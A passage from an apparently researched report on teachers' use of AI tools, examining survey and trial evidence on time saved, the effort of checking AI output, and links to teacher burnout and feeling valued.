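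Teachers can read and correct what AI produces for the tasks at the top of the table before any pupil sees it. A mistake in a grade affects a pupil directly, which may be why fewer teachers use AI for grading. According to Ash, 57% of teachers who used AI for grading and feedback said it improved the quality of that work, compared with 74% for administrative work.

Gallup's categories are broad, and one lesson can involve several of them. Fortune (2025) described a geometry lesson that ChatGPT wrote for a teacher at a dual-language school in Dallas. The lesson explained the shapes and angles on a soccer field, suggested discussion questions and proposed that pupils design a stadium with rulers and protractors. The teacher also has ChatGPT translate everything into Spanish. A special education teacher in Grand Rapids, Michigan, told EdSurge (2025) that she uses AI for lesson plans, messages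 to families and parts of individualized education programs, which set out the support a pupil with a disability will get. *What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI?* (Prothero, 2026) mentions uses further from the classroom, such as chatbots that educators have built to advise new teachers and to coach students for job interviews.

### Adapting a passage to three reading levels

Suppose a seventh-grade history teacher has a 400-word passage on the Stamp Act, Britain's 1765 tax on its American colonies. Some of her students read at a third-grade level and others at a ninth-grade level, but she wants them all to discuss it together.

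A teacher pastes a passage into a chatbot and asks for three versions, for readers at about grades 3, 6 and 9. She tells it to keep the names, the dates and the word "repeal", which she plans to teach. A specialized tool has separate boxes for much the same information. According to TeachersFirst, a guide to classroom technology, teachers using the MagicSchool platform can set the grade level, text level or topic, then adjust the length or ask for a translation.

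The tool returns three passages within seconds, and the teacher has to check them. The original might say that Parliament repealed the tax in 1766 after London merchants complained that a colonial boycott was ruining them. The third-grade version might say that people in America stopped buying British goods, so the king felt sorry for them and ended the tax. That version is easy to read, but it has the wrong decision-maker and an invented motive, and it omits the word "repeal". Today's better models seldom make errors this crude, but any simplification leaves something out, and omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

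She also needs to check that pupils can answer her discussion question, "Why did Parliament repeal the tax?", from all three versions. If the easiest one leaves out the merchants, the weakest readers won't be able to answer. She needs to check the reading level too, because short sentences can still contain ideas that are hard for a nine-year-old. She can fix any problems herself or tell the tool what to change.

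None of this requires her to enter anything about her pupils, but MagicSchool's Writing Feedback tool needs a pupil's grade level and work, along with a description of the assignment. She can also add a marking rubric.

### What heavy users of one platform do

Unlike surveys, a platform's activity records don't rely on teachers' memories. In August 2026, SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford University, published an analysis of about 87,000 American educators on MagicSchool, which has more than 80 AI tools for teachers. These educators were in the top 5% of users by the number of days they visited the platform between May 2023 and November 2025.

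The top 5% of educators on MagicSchool used it on at least 52 days. For someone who joined at the start, 52 days is fewer than two a month, although many will have joined later and used it more intensively. The other 95% used it on fewer days, so most people who open an account are light users at best.

The researchers counted threads, meaning separate conversations or tabs in which a user generates something. Raina, a general-purpose chatbot, was the most popular tool, with about 18% of threads and a similar share at every grade level. Text Rewriter and tools for writing emails were also among the most used. Text Rewriter adapts existing text, so it could adapt the Stamp Act passage. The ten most popular tools at each grade level accounted for about 65% of threads.

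Elementary teachers used tools for administration, communication and student support more than other teachers did. Their greater use of student support tools came mostly from Text Rewriter. Middle and high school teachers made more use of tools for quizzes, worksheets, lesson plans and feedback on pupils' work. Stanford SCALE suggests that this reflects the age of the pupils. Written exams and comments on essays are of little use to children who are still learning to read, but messages to their families about practicing at home may help.

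That explanation is plausible, but the researchers' conclusion that specialized tools give teachers more value than a general assistant is weaker. They infer this because some categories of specialized tools had more threads than the chatbot category at every grade level. But the chatbot category is almost entirely Raina, while other categories combine many tools, and a group of tools can easily have more threads than the single most popular one. Teachers who prefer a general chatbot may also use ChatGPT instead, and MagicSchool has no record of that use.

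The study also found that teachers of older pupils more often used tools that require a grade level. Stanford SCALE sees this as a sign that these teachers have a greater need to match material to academic standards. The finding may also partly reflect MagicSchool's choice of which tools require a grade. Text Rewriter doesn't, so an elementary teacher who uses it to make a passage easier isn't counted as using a grade-specific tool.

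MagicSchool's records and Gallup's survey agree reasonably well, since both show heavy use of AI for adapting and creating materials. Feedback looks more important in the records. MagicSchool also listed Writing Feedback among its five most popular teacher tools of 2025, along with Text Rewriter and its quiz, worksheet and lesson-plan tools, yet only 16% of the teachers Gallup surveyed used AI for grading at least monthly. However, the records count threads, while Gallup counts teachers. A teacher could create 120 threads to get feedback on 120 essays and only one to plan the next unit, but Gallup would count that teacher once for each task.

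MagicSchool's heavy users are a poor guide to teachers in general because they chose the platform and kept using it, while most people who found it useless dropped out of the sample. The heavy users' most common subject was English language arts, which suits a platform whose tools mostly produce and revise text. Their mix of grade levels was further from the national mix than that of all MagicSchool's American teachers. The records also can't show whether a teacher used a worksheet in class or deleted it.

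### Who uses AI most

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 60% of teachers had used AI for work, including 66% of high school teachers and 69% of early-career teachers. The figure was 65% in suburban schools, 58% in urban schools and 57% in towns and rural areas. If high school teachers made up a third of the sample, 57% of the other teachers had used AI, and the nine-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. Stanford SCALE's point about young children may explain part of that gap, because worksheets, assessments and grading matter more once pupils can read and write.

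These are differences of degree. *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, a University of Illinois summary of answers from nearly 900 teachers in the state, reported AI users in every subject and grade band. The researchers didn't weight the answers to match the makeup of the state's teachers, so the results are better evidence of how widely use has spread than of its exact level.

High school teachers were also among the most likely to oppose AI in schools. Gallup connects this opposition to their students, who use AI more than younger students do. In a related survey, 35% of high school students said that most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to, compared with 24% of middle school students. Teachers may find AI useful for their own work and still not want their students to use it.

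In Utecht's age breakdown of the October 2026 results, use was highest among educators aged 40 to 49, at 67%, and lowest among those aged 60 and over, at 46%. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding about early-career teachers, most of whom are presumably younger than 40.

Both findings can be true. Some people start teaching at 42, so age and experience aren't the same thing. The 2026 sample may also include principals, few of whom are new to working in schools. Mid-career teachers may have caught up during the year between the surveys.

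Educators under 40 may not be far behind those in their forties. If people in their forties made up 30% of the 2026 sample and those aged 60 and over made up 10%, everyone else must have averaged about 57% for the total to be 59%. If educators in their fifties were a fifth of the sample and half of them used AI, the figure for those under 40 would be about 61%. That is six points below the figure for people in their forties, and with groups of this size the margin of error on the difference would be at least five points. The 21-point gap between people in their forties and those aged 60 and over is far too large to be due to chance.

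So there is good evidence that the oldest educators use AI least, but not that educators in their forties use it more than younger ones. Younger people aren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI either. *Here's What Aspiring Teachers Think of Using AI for Instruction* (Klein, 2026) reports that many aspiring teachers are skeptical about the value of AI tools in their future careers. The newsletter Edtech Insiders describes a study of 508 teachers in six countries in which age had a negligible effect on trust in AI, but teachers who were confident in their ability to understand and use it trusted it more. Teachers who trust AI don't necessarily use it, though, and the confident teachers may have gained their confidence by using it.

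### Why some teachers don't use it

The most detailed list of non-users' reasons dates from January 2024, when Education Week (2024) reported that 46% of teachers hadn't explored AI tools because they had more important priorities. A foreign language teacher in South Dakota who was preparing four courses and a new curriculum couldn't find the time to learn. A health teacher in Nevada said that stopping fights between pupils took the whole day and left no time even for lessons. The next most common reason was not knowing how to use the tools, and the rest of the top five also concerned a lack of knowledge or support.

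Prothero reports that 44% of teachers, principals and district leaders in an October 2025 survey had received no training in using AI for their work. But a lack of training can't fully explain differences in use, because many teachers learn on their own. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 52% had taught themselves to use AI, while 31% had received training from their school or district.

Other teachers object to the technology itself. Some educators who answered an Education Week survey in March and April 2024 had never tried AI, had no plans to and didn't believe it should be used in K-12 schools (Education Week, 2024). In summer 2025, many of the 559 educators who answered another of its surveys wrote that AI was undermining students' learning (Education Week, 2025). Gallup found in spring 2025 that 56% of teachers who had used AI favored its use in schools, compared with 16% of those who hadn't.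 This is probably both because teachers who dislike AI avoid it and because using it wins some teachers over.

Math teachers have their own objections. A specialist told Education Week (2025) that pupils could easily have AI answer their questions, that the models made many mistakes in math, and that they often failed to explain the steps even when the answer was right. The complaint about mistakes is out of date for the best models, which can now do math well beyond school level. But better models make the first problem worse, since a pupil who copies a correct, well-explained solution has still skipped the exercise.

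In November 2026, educators were still divided over AI's role in education, according to written survey responses presented in *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026). AI can be both the "Timesaver" and the "Shortcut Around Learning" of the article's subtitle, because teachers can use it to save time while students use it to avoid learning. In 2025, Education Week quoted an educator who used AI for planning and organizing ideas but wrote that some students were using it "to outright cheat".

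Some teachers therefore refuse only AI used with students. In *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*, Shuller, who teaches seventh-grade literacy, argues for a low-tech classroom based on research into how children learn to read. Shuller had once proposed a project in which pupils would compare their own word maps (diagrams of a word's meaning and connections) with maps made by AI, but only after a professor had rejected several proposals without AI and recommended looking into educational technology. A teacher could share Shuller's view of the classroom and still plan lessons with a chatbot at home.

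Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of today's non-users why they don't use AI, and the answers have probably changed. AI use has nearly doubled since the survey in which "other priorities" was the top reason, and the teachers who lacked only time or know-how were the easiest to bring in. Those who object on principle probably make up a larger share of the remaining non-users, and more training is unlikely to persuade them.

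## How many hours does AI save a teacher?

AI probably saves the average teacher who uses it an hour or two a week. The best-known estimate, which Gallup reported in June 2025, is 5.9 hours a week for teachers who used AI at least weekly. The Walton Family Foundation equated that with six weeks per school year in *The AI Dividend* (2025). A later poll and two randomized trials point to smaller savings, though none measured quite the same thing.

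### From single tasks to six weeks

Gallup never asked teachers how much time AI saved them in total. It built the total from answers about single tasks, in five steps that Gallup describes at the end of its report:

1. It asked everyone who had used AI for work that school year how often they used it for each of nine tasks.
2. For each task with at least monthly AI use, it asked whether AI saved time, had no effect or took more time.
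3. Teachers who reported a saving or a loss estimated its size in hours per week, to the nearest half hour.
4. Gallup counted savings as positive, losses as negative and "no effect" as zero, then trimmed the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results for each task.
5. It added up each teacher's results for six of the nine tasks and averaged the totals of the weekly users.

To avoid counting the same time twice, it left out preparing to teach, supplementing instruction and one-on-one tutoring. The table shows how the calculation might work for an imaginary teacher.

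| Task | How often she uses AI | Her answer | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making worksheets | Weekly | Saves time | 1.5 |
| Making assessments | Monthly | Saves time | 1.0 |
| Modifying materials | Weekly | No effect | 0 |
| Grading and feedback | Monthly | Takes more time | −0.5 |
| Analyzing student data | Never | – | 0 |
| Administrative work | Weekly | Saves time | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

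Gallup multiplied 5.9 hours by 37.4, the average number of weeks in a teacher's contract, to get about 221 hours a year. It then divided by 37.5, the contracted hours in a week, to get 5.9 weeks. Because 37.4 and 37.5 are almost equal, any number of hours per week converts to about the same number of weeks per year, so "six weeks" adds no information to "5.9 hours". Gallup's earlier research also put teachers' average week at 50 hours, and 221 hours is only 4.4 weeks of that length. The saving would be spread across the year at about 70 minutes per school day, rather than taken as weeks off.

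### Where errors can build up

The teachers' estimates of hours are the weakest part of the calculation. Gallup asked for a weekly figure for each task, even if a teacher used AI for it only once a month. Suppose the teacher in the table writes one test a month and AI saves her an hour on it. The right answer is about 15 minutes a week, but she could easily give the hour she remembers. Correcting that answer would cut her weekly total from 3 hours to about 2.25.

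Gallup's figure for monthly users suggests that many teachers made this mistake. These teachers supposedly saved 2.9 hours a week, or about 12.6 hours a month, although they did not use AI weekly for any task. If they used it once a month for each of three tasks, each use would have to save more than four hours. That is hard to believe as an average, though it could happen with a big pile of essays. If they were reporting the saving per use, the true figure would be closer to 0.7 hours a week. Weekly users also have tasks for which they use AI only monthly, so the same mistake would inflate their 5.9 hours, though by less.

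Rounding may add to the problem. A teacher who saves ten minutes a week on worksheets has just told Gallup that AI saves her time, so she will probably enter half an hour rather than zero. If she did this for all six tasks, her total would rise from one hour to three. The categories can also overlap despite Gallup's precautions, because simplifying a worksheet for a struggling reader is arguably both "making worksheets" and "modifying materials". Trimming extreme answers task by task doesn't prevent an implausible total either. A teacher who claims three hours for each of six tasks might have every answer accepted, for a total of 18 hours.

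In *The Myth of AI Time Savings*, a history teacher who writes as fitzyhistory raises a different objection. A teacher might spend 20 minutes making an elaborate worksheet with AI, think it would have taken an hour by hand, and report saving 40 minutes. But if she would never have made the worksheet without AI, she has spent an extra 20 minutes, though her pupils may well be better off. This objection seems right, and it applies to any survey that asks people how much time a tool saves them. It is hard to say how common such worksheets are, but many teachers would probably not modify materials for individual pupils, one of Gallup's six tasks, without AI.

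Some of the errors would make the estimate too low. Gallup left out preparing to teach, the most common use of AI, so it missed any time saved on lesson plans that the other categories didn't cover. According to Ash, between 60% and 84% of teachers who used AI for a given task said it saved time, and 7% or fewer said it took more. Only very large errors would turn the average saving into a loss, but smaller errors of the kinds described above could account for several of the 5.9 hours.

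### The average across all teachers

In Gallup's survey, 32% of teachers used AI weekly. If each of them saved 5.9 hours a week and other teachers saved nothing, the average across all teachers would be 1.9 hours a week (0.32 × 5.9), or about 4% of a 50-hour week.

Monthly users made up between 5% and 28% of all teachers, judging by Gallup's figures on how often teachers used AI. If they saved 2.9 hours each, including them would raise the average to between 2.0 and 2.7 hours. Gallup published the average across all teachers only for schools with an AI policy, where it was 2.3 hours, and schools without one, where it was 1.7 hours.

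So even by Gallup's figures, a district can't expect six extra weeks from each teacher. A school with 50 teachers like those in the survey would gain about 94 hours a week from its weekly users, nearly all of it from 16 people.

### Why NPR's poll found smaller savings

In a spring 2026 poll for NPR, Ipsos asked only the 339 teachers who had ever used AI for their work roughly how much time, if any, they save because of AI tools in their teaching. The last column below multiplies their answers by 62%, the share of all teachers who had used AI for their work.

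| Time saved per week | Share of AI users | Share of all teachers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 hours | 8% | 5% |
| 3-5 hours | 14% | 9% |
| 1-2 hours | 34% | 21% |
| Less than one hour | 29% | 18% |
| None | 14% | 9% |
| Had not used AI for work, or skipped the question | – | 38% |

NPR reported that 63% of these teachers saved two hours or less. That figure combines the "1-2 hours" and "less than one hour" groups and leaves out the 14% who saved no time. With that group included, 77% of AI users saved no more than two hours. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on the 63% is about six points.

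The survey answers are ranges, so the average can only be estimated. If teachers who answered "less than one hour" save half an hour on average, the two middle groups save 1.5 and 4 hours, and the top group saves 7, then the average AI user saves about 1.8 hours a week. The average across all teachers is about 1.1 hours.

At first sight, the two surveys are compatible. Gallup's 5.9-hour figure covers only weekly users, while Ipsos included people who had tried AI once. Gallup also reported a mean, which a few people with very large savings can raise. If nine teachers save one hour each and the tenth saves 20, the mean is 2.9 hours.

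But these differences can't explain the whole gap. Gallup's weekly users were about a third of all teachers, roughly half the 62% whom Ipsos counted as users. Suppose the weekly users were the half of Ipsos's users who saved the most time. That half would include everyone who saved three hours or more, plus some of the 1-2 hour group. Even if everyone in the 3-5 hour group saved five hours and everyone in the 1-2 hour group saved two, those who saved more than five hours would have to average 21 hours a week, which hardly anyone saves, to bring the half's mean up to 5.9.

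The rest of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. People tend to give a larger total when they estimate each part separately than when they estimate the whole at once. Gallup added up as many as six estimates, while Ipsos asked for one. Ipsos's figure may also be too low, because its list of answers ended at "more than 5 hours," which makes such savings seem unusual. Better tools can't explain the gap, because Ipsos did its survey a year after Gallup and found smaller savings.

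Some of the savings in the Ipsos poll may also have been too small to matter. About 85% of the AI users reported saving at least some time, but only 69% said AI had made them more productive and efficient.

### What the trials measured

A randomized trial doesn't depend on teachers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools, and very few of those concerned American teachers. The two most useful trials of teachers' time took place in England. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching, commissioned both, and the National Foundation for Educational Research ran them.

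The first trial took place in the summer term of 2024 and involved 259 science teachers at 68 schools. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 34 schools to each of two groups. They asked teachers in one group to use ChatGPT to prepare science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13) and gave them an online guide. They asked the other group not to use generative AI for those lessons. The teachers recorded their preparation time in an online diary every week for ten weeks.

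In the last five weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes in the other group. A panel of science teachers ranked samples of the resources without knowing how their colleagues had made them, and the researchers found no difference in quality. However, Poet and Aston acknowledge in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that they received fewer samples than they had hoped for and that teachers chose which ones to send. If the ChatGPT group had produced some poor worksheets, the panel would probably not have seen them.

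The 25-minute saving applied to only part of each teacher's job. The average participant taught Year 7 and 8 science for about five hours a week and typically used ChatGPT for only a third of those lessons. If the saving grew in proportion to teaching hours, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons a week would save about 1.7 hours. The teachers also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. According to NFER, it was the free model at the time.

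The second trial better shows the effect across a whole timetable. It tested Aila, a planning tool from Oak National Academy, a public body that produces curriculum materials. After a teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, which the teacher then refines. The trial ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025 with 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 at 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons in all subjects. The comparison group spent 3 hours and 19 minutes, so the saving was about 49 minutes, or 24%. The Aila group's resources were no worse than the comparison group's.

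Teachers in the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila, so the trial measured what Aila adds to whatever teachers already use. The saving compared with using no AI could be larger.

The size of the saving is puzzling because teachers used Aila for only around 7% of their lessons in an average week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend...*, and they used it less as the term went on. If they taught 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, so Aila would have to save almost half an hour on each. That is possible if they kept it for unfamiliar topics they had to plan from scratch, where teachers did find it most useful. But the teachers in both trials knew which group they were in and timed themselves, and those who had agreed to test a time-saving tool might have slightly overstated the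 saving in their diaries. The foundation has high confidence in both results, and the finding that AI saves preparation time looks solid, though the exact number of minutes is less certain.

The trials make it hard to accept 5.9 hours as a typical saving, even for weekly users. If AI cut their work by 24% to 31%, as in the trials, teachers would save that much only if the tasks took 19 to 25 hours a week without AI, on top of teaching. Frequent users may save a larger share of their time than the teachers in the trials did, and Gallup's list included grading and administration, which the trials left out. But even if AI halved the time spent on all six tasks, they would have to take almost 12 hours a week without AI for teachers to save 5.9 hours.

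### Larger estimates from weaker studies

Before the Aila trial, Oak National Academy estimated the saving at around three and a half hours a week, based on its own research with about 60 teachers, according to Booth in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. That is more than four times the saving found in the trial, and slightly more than the total time the trial's comparison group spent preparing lessons.

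*ConnectED* (2026), a paper by the developers of a planning tool for Vietnamese schools, reports that the tool cut the preparation of a 45-minute lesson from 3-4 hours to 15-20 minutes. Teachers can't normally spend three hours on every lesson, so the comparison is with unusually thorough preparation. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of a planning tool for low-resource schools, teachers saved an average of 2.02 hours a week compared with before they had it. Some of this came from no longer handwriting plans in a required format, a chore that a word processor could also have shortened. The savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. If they followed a bell curve, nearly a third of the teachers spent more time on planning than before.

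Teachers who used Colleague AI, a platform for schools, spent an average of 3.7 hours on it over 12 sessions, according to activity records in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026), a midyear report. If that covers about 18 weeks, it comes to about 12 minutes a week. These teachers may also have used ChatGPT, and a few minutes with a chatbot can replace an hour of typing. Still, most used the platform only lightly, which is unlikely to save anyone several hours every week.

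Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily shorten the working week either. YouGov surveyed 1,033 British teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology exhibition. Of those who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload but only 35% said they worked fewer hours, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. Another 55% worked the same hours as before, and 4% worked more. One in ten said AI had increased their workload, according to Kenney's *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (2026).

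### The cost of checking, rewriting and learning

The time AI saves on a task is the time the task takes by hand, minus the time spent writing the request, checking the result and fixing it. Whether AI saves any time often depends on how long the checking takes.

Michele Naber, who teaches biology in California, told NPR that AI cut the time she needs to write multiple-choice questions from an hour or more to five minutes. Joann Purcell, a math teacher near Chicago, doesn't find AI reliable enough to write math questions. Since she has to look for the mistakes, she told NPR, "I might as well just write the question myself".

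Both could be right, because some questions are much quicker to check than others. Suppose each question takes three minutes to write, so 20 take an hour. A biology teacher can probably see in 15 seconds whether a question about the parts of a cell has the right answer, so checking 20 takes five minutes. A math teacher has to work through each problem. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes, and if four questions are wrong, rewriting them takes another 12. She saves eight minutes, minus the time she spent on the request.

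The best current models seldom make mistakes in school math, but a teacher who checks all 20 questions still spends 40 minutes doing so. If they are all right, she saves only the 12 minutes of rewriting. She can save most of the hour only by trusting the tool and checking few or none of the questions. Some reported savings probably come from teachers who do this. A diary of preparation time doesn't show whether a teacher checked efficiently or didn't check at all.

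This matters most for teachers who are unsure of their subject. They saved more time than others in both English trials, but Poet and Aston point out that checking may be more work for them. A biology specialist who has to teach physics gains a lot from a ready-made worksheet on circuits, but is also more likely than a physics specialist to miss an error in it.

Accurate material can also need rewriting. In the ChatGPT trial, the chatbot's usual style was too dense for many pupils aged 11 to 13, and the teachers who adapted texts successfully typically specified a reading age. Many teachers in the Aila trial also had to adapt its output before using it in class. Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania, who has run a trial of AI with teachers in Turkey, uses AI to build games and polls for his own university courses. He says the first version looks great, but its examples and numbers often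 make no sense until he works on them. Improving them takes as long as he saved, he says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*: "It's not a time saver". He was talking about games he would not otherwise have had time to build, so he may still have benefited.

Overseeing AI can also be tiring, which a count of hours doesn't measure. fitzyhistory cites a study of nearly 1,500 American workers by the consulting firm BCG, in which those who had to oversee a lot of AI output reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue. The workers weren't teachers, and the strain may have come from demanding jobs that also gave them more AI output to oversee. But a teacher who spends an evening proofreading AI-generated quizzes might feel a similar fatigue.

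Learning the tools also takes time. In *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) list refining prompts, verifying output, and dealing with concerns about fairness and authorship as new work that AI creates for teachers. The ChatGPT trial's headline result leaves out most of the learning time because it covers only weeks six to ten. If a teacher needed five hours to learn the tool and then saved 25 minutes a week, she would break even after 12 weeks, or about a third of a school year. After that, she would save time overall unless the tool changed so much that she had to relearn it.

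Training might shorten that period. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers rarely asked the chatbot to improve its first answer, although doing so made a big difference. Those who used it for more lessons and scored well on a quiz about effective use spent less time preparing than the others. They may have been more efficient to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the knowledge saved them time. The next trial in the series, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend...*, will test this more directly. From February to May 2027, some college departments will receive short practical guidance on Microsoft's AI assistant while others carry on as usual, and teachers in both groups will record their planning time each week.

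## Does the saved time go to the work teachers value most?

Teachers say some of the saved time goes to the work they value most, but nobody seems to have measured how much. They also report using it for emails and to get home earlier. It is still unclear whether AI makes educators feel more valued or less burned out, and the October 2026 results don't resolve this.

### What educators said about mattering

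Mattering combines feeling valued with feeling that one adds value to others. A teacher can have one without the other if, for example, she knows that she taught a struggling child to read but her principal never noticed. Gallup wanted to know how mattering relates to burnout and to educators' plans to stay in K-12 education. In earlier research cited by EdSurge, Gallup found that badly burned-out workers were 2.6 times more likely than other workers to be job hunting.

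Only 35% of educators told Gallup that they matter a great deal at their school. Helping a student through something difficult makes 85% feel they matter a great deal, but just 9% said the same of administrative or required paperwork. Among educators who incorporate creative production daily or weekly, 42% feel they matter a great deal, compared with 22% of those who never do. Among those who feel they matter little or not at all, 68% reported frequent burnout and fewer than half expected to stay in education long term, according to the Walton Family Foundation.

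The gap between the 85% and the 35% means that at least half of all educators feel strongly that they matter when they help a student, but not at their school in general. One possible reason is that they rarely have time to help anyone, in which case AI might make a difference. Another is that they help students every day but nobody in charge appreciates it, in which case writing worksheets faster won't change much. ASCD's *How Mattering Matters for Educators* gives some support to the second explanation. It describes being able to be oneself at work as one element of mattering, and perhaps the hardest to achieve, because it often requires changing the school's culture.

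### Does AI take over the paperwork?

These results suggest an argument for AI. Educators usually feel that they matter when they help students, but rarely when they do paperwork. If AI did the paperwork, teachers could spend more time with students, feel that they matter more and burn out less. Utecht accepts most of this argument, and would gladly let AI draft the parent newsletter so that a teacher can sit with a student who is stuck.

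Teachers use AI more for preparing lessons than for paperwork. In 2025, 72% of them didn't use it even monthly for administrative work, the part of the job that educators find least rewarding. For teachers who love designing lessons, AI may be taking over work they value while they still do the paperwork themselves.

Some paperwork is also hard to hand over to AI. A report on a fight in the corridor depends on details that only the teacher who saw it knows. A chatbot can tidy up the wording, but typing in the facts may take as long as filling in the form. Still, teachers who use AI for administrative work mostly like the results, and for each task Gallup asked about, no more than 16% of users thought AI made the quality of their work worse.

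Administrators can also use AI themselves. *Can AI Take on the Grunt Work* (Jiang, 2026) describes Mike Ginestre, a superintendent in Amherst, New York, who is encouraging his district to try AI on administrative jobs such as planning bus routes. He also built a tool to sort the evidence he gathers when he observes teachers. District office staff are the first to save time this way. Teachers benefit only if the district then asks less of them or gives them more help.

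### What teachers do with the time

When the Walton Family Foundation announced Gallup's 2025 estimate of the time AI saves, it said teachers could "reinvest" that time in other areas. That statement doesn't show how teachers actually used the time. Fast Company Middle East quotes a more specific list from the same study: more nuanced feedback for students, individualized lessons, emails, and getting home to their families at a more reasonable hour.

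Feedback and individualized lessons are for students, but teachers do much of that work alone, which isn't the same as helping a student through something difficult. Emails could be about a child in trouble or about routine logistics. The list also has no percentages, so it doesn't show whether most of the saved time reaches students or very little does.

Individual teachers describe both kinds of use. Joe Ackerman, who teaches fifth grade in Colorado, told Education Week (2025) that AI had freed up time for teaching. In Route Fifty's *Could AI prevent teacher burnout?* (2025), a special education teacher named Gauck described nights at the computer, looking for ways to engage about 20 students, each with different needs. She said AI would have been "amazing" when her three sons were growing up, so she seems to have been thinking of her family at least as much as her students.

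In the October 2026 survey, 64% of AI users reported gaining time for the work they value most. This is better evidence than a few interviews, but it doesn't show what that work was or how much time they gained for it. YouGov's survey of British teachers adds a little detail. The 35% of AI users who worked fewer hours gained at least some time for life outside school. For the 55% whose hours stayed the same, any time AI saved went into other work, though it's unclear what kind.

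The two English trials can't settle this either, because they timed lesson preparation but didn't record what teachers did afterward. A better study would give an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers and have all participants record their activities, including those at home, on a few randomly chosen days. Nobody appears to have done this with American teachers. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) raises the possibility that teachers save time while their students learn less, so the study would also have to measure student learning separately.

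### Would burnout fall?

Even if teachers spent all the saved time with students, burnout might not fall. The 68% figure shows that burnout is common among educators who feel they matter little, but exhaustion can also make people feel that nothing they do matters, and a hostile principal could cause both. The figure is also hard to interpret without the rate for other educators. The relationship would be weak if 60% of them reported frequent burnout, but strong if only 25% did.

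Gallup asked the same 1,952 people about AI and burnout, so it could check whether AI users are less burned out. Comparing the roughly 1,150 users with the 800 non-users would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points before weighting, which is small enough to detect a moderate difference. But neither Gallup, in its summary of the report, nor Utecht mentions such a comparison for burnout or for feeling that one matters. Without one, the survey can't show that AI users do better on either measure. Even if they did, it might be because teachers who aren't exhausted have more energy to learn new tools.

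The closest evidence comes from researchers writing in Education Week in April 2026. They think confidence in using AI may help teachers feel effective at the work that matters most, and so reduce strain and anxiety. But they had only teachers' own reports from a single point in time, and they say they aren't claiming AI will improve mental health.

National trends in morale are weak evidence of AI's effect on teachers. Education Week's *New Report Shows Slight Drop in U.S. Teacher Morale* (2026) describes a morale index that runs from −100 to +100. The index rose in 2024-25, when AI use was growing fast, then fell from +18 to +13 in 2025-26, when about six in ten teachers were using AI. Morale might have fallen further without AI, or AI might have had nothing to do with it. Teachers' written answers also mentioned student behavior, which chatbots can do little to change.

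Many of the other pressures on teachers also have little to do with paperwork:

- In Gallup's survey of early 2026, 77% of teachers who faced unrealistic expectations reported frequent burnout. That is higher than the 68% among educators who feel they matter little, although the two surveys covered different groups.
- Nearly half of Massachusetts public school teachers don't find the work sustainable, according to UMass Poll's *Annual Massachusetts Educator Survey Finds Teachers Want More Support* (2026). Asked how to keep teachers in the profession, 85% cited higher salaries and 66% cited more support staff, such as counselors.
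- AFT (2026), a national teachers' union, found teachers stressed, working second jobs and spending hundreds of dollars of their own money on classroom supplies.

A union has an obvious interest in higher pay, but Gallup also found that most teachers have a second job. Some of them may spend an hour saved by AI on that job. The Massachusetts teachers also wanted more time for tasks outside the classroom, so AI could ease one of their problems. But an hour or two is only 2% to 4% of a 50-hour week. Saving that much time could make a bad week more bearable, but it seems unlikely to reduce burnout much.

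### New duties can fill the gap

Utecht worries most that schools will fill any saved time with a new initiative, another data meeting or one more form. In the Aila trial, teachers saved about 49 minutes a week, and a weekly 45-minute meeting would use up nearly all of that.

Schools tend to add duties. In a survey by K12 Coalition, an education company, about four in five educators said their duties had expanded well beyond instruction. The company complains that administrative tasks keep multiplying "with nothing ever removed". AI could make this worse. If a principal knows that a chatbot can write a progress report in two minutes, it is easier to ask for one every week. The teacher would still have to check 25 reports, and the parents would have to read them.

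Teachers can also use up the saved time themselves, for example if they feel obliged to make three versions of a worksheet instead of one. This may help pupils, but the teacher doesn't finish work any earlier.

College instructors may be having a similar experience. Among those who used generative AI daily, 36% said their workload had decreased, 26% said it had increased and 39% saw no change, according to eCampus News' *Faculty workload can drop with daily AI use* (2025). New duties may be one reason most of these daily users did not report a lighter workload, but checking AI's output and dealing with students' use of it also take time.

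### What teachers learn from reading student work

A different objection is that some time-consuming tasks are worth doing slowly. In THE Journal's *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (2026), Cristi Ford points out that reading students' work not only produces a grade but also helps teachers spot misconceptions and see where their own teaching needs to change.

Ford is the chief learning officer of D2L, which sells the Brightspace learning platform and Lumi, a set of AI tools for it. The article draws on research by Digital Promise into how faculty and staff at seven higher education institutions used Lumi. D2L supported the research and summarized it in *Beyond the Hype* (2026).

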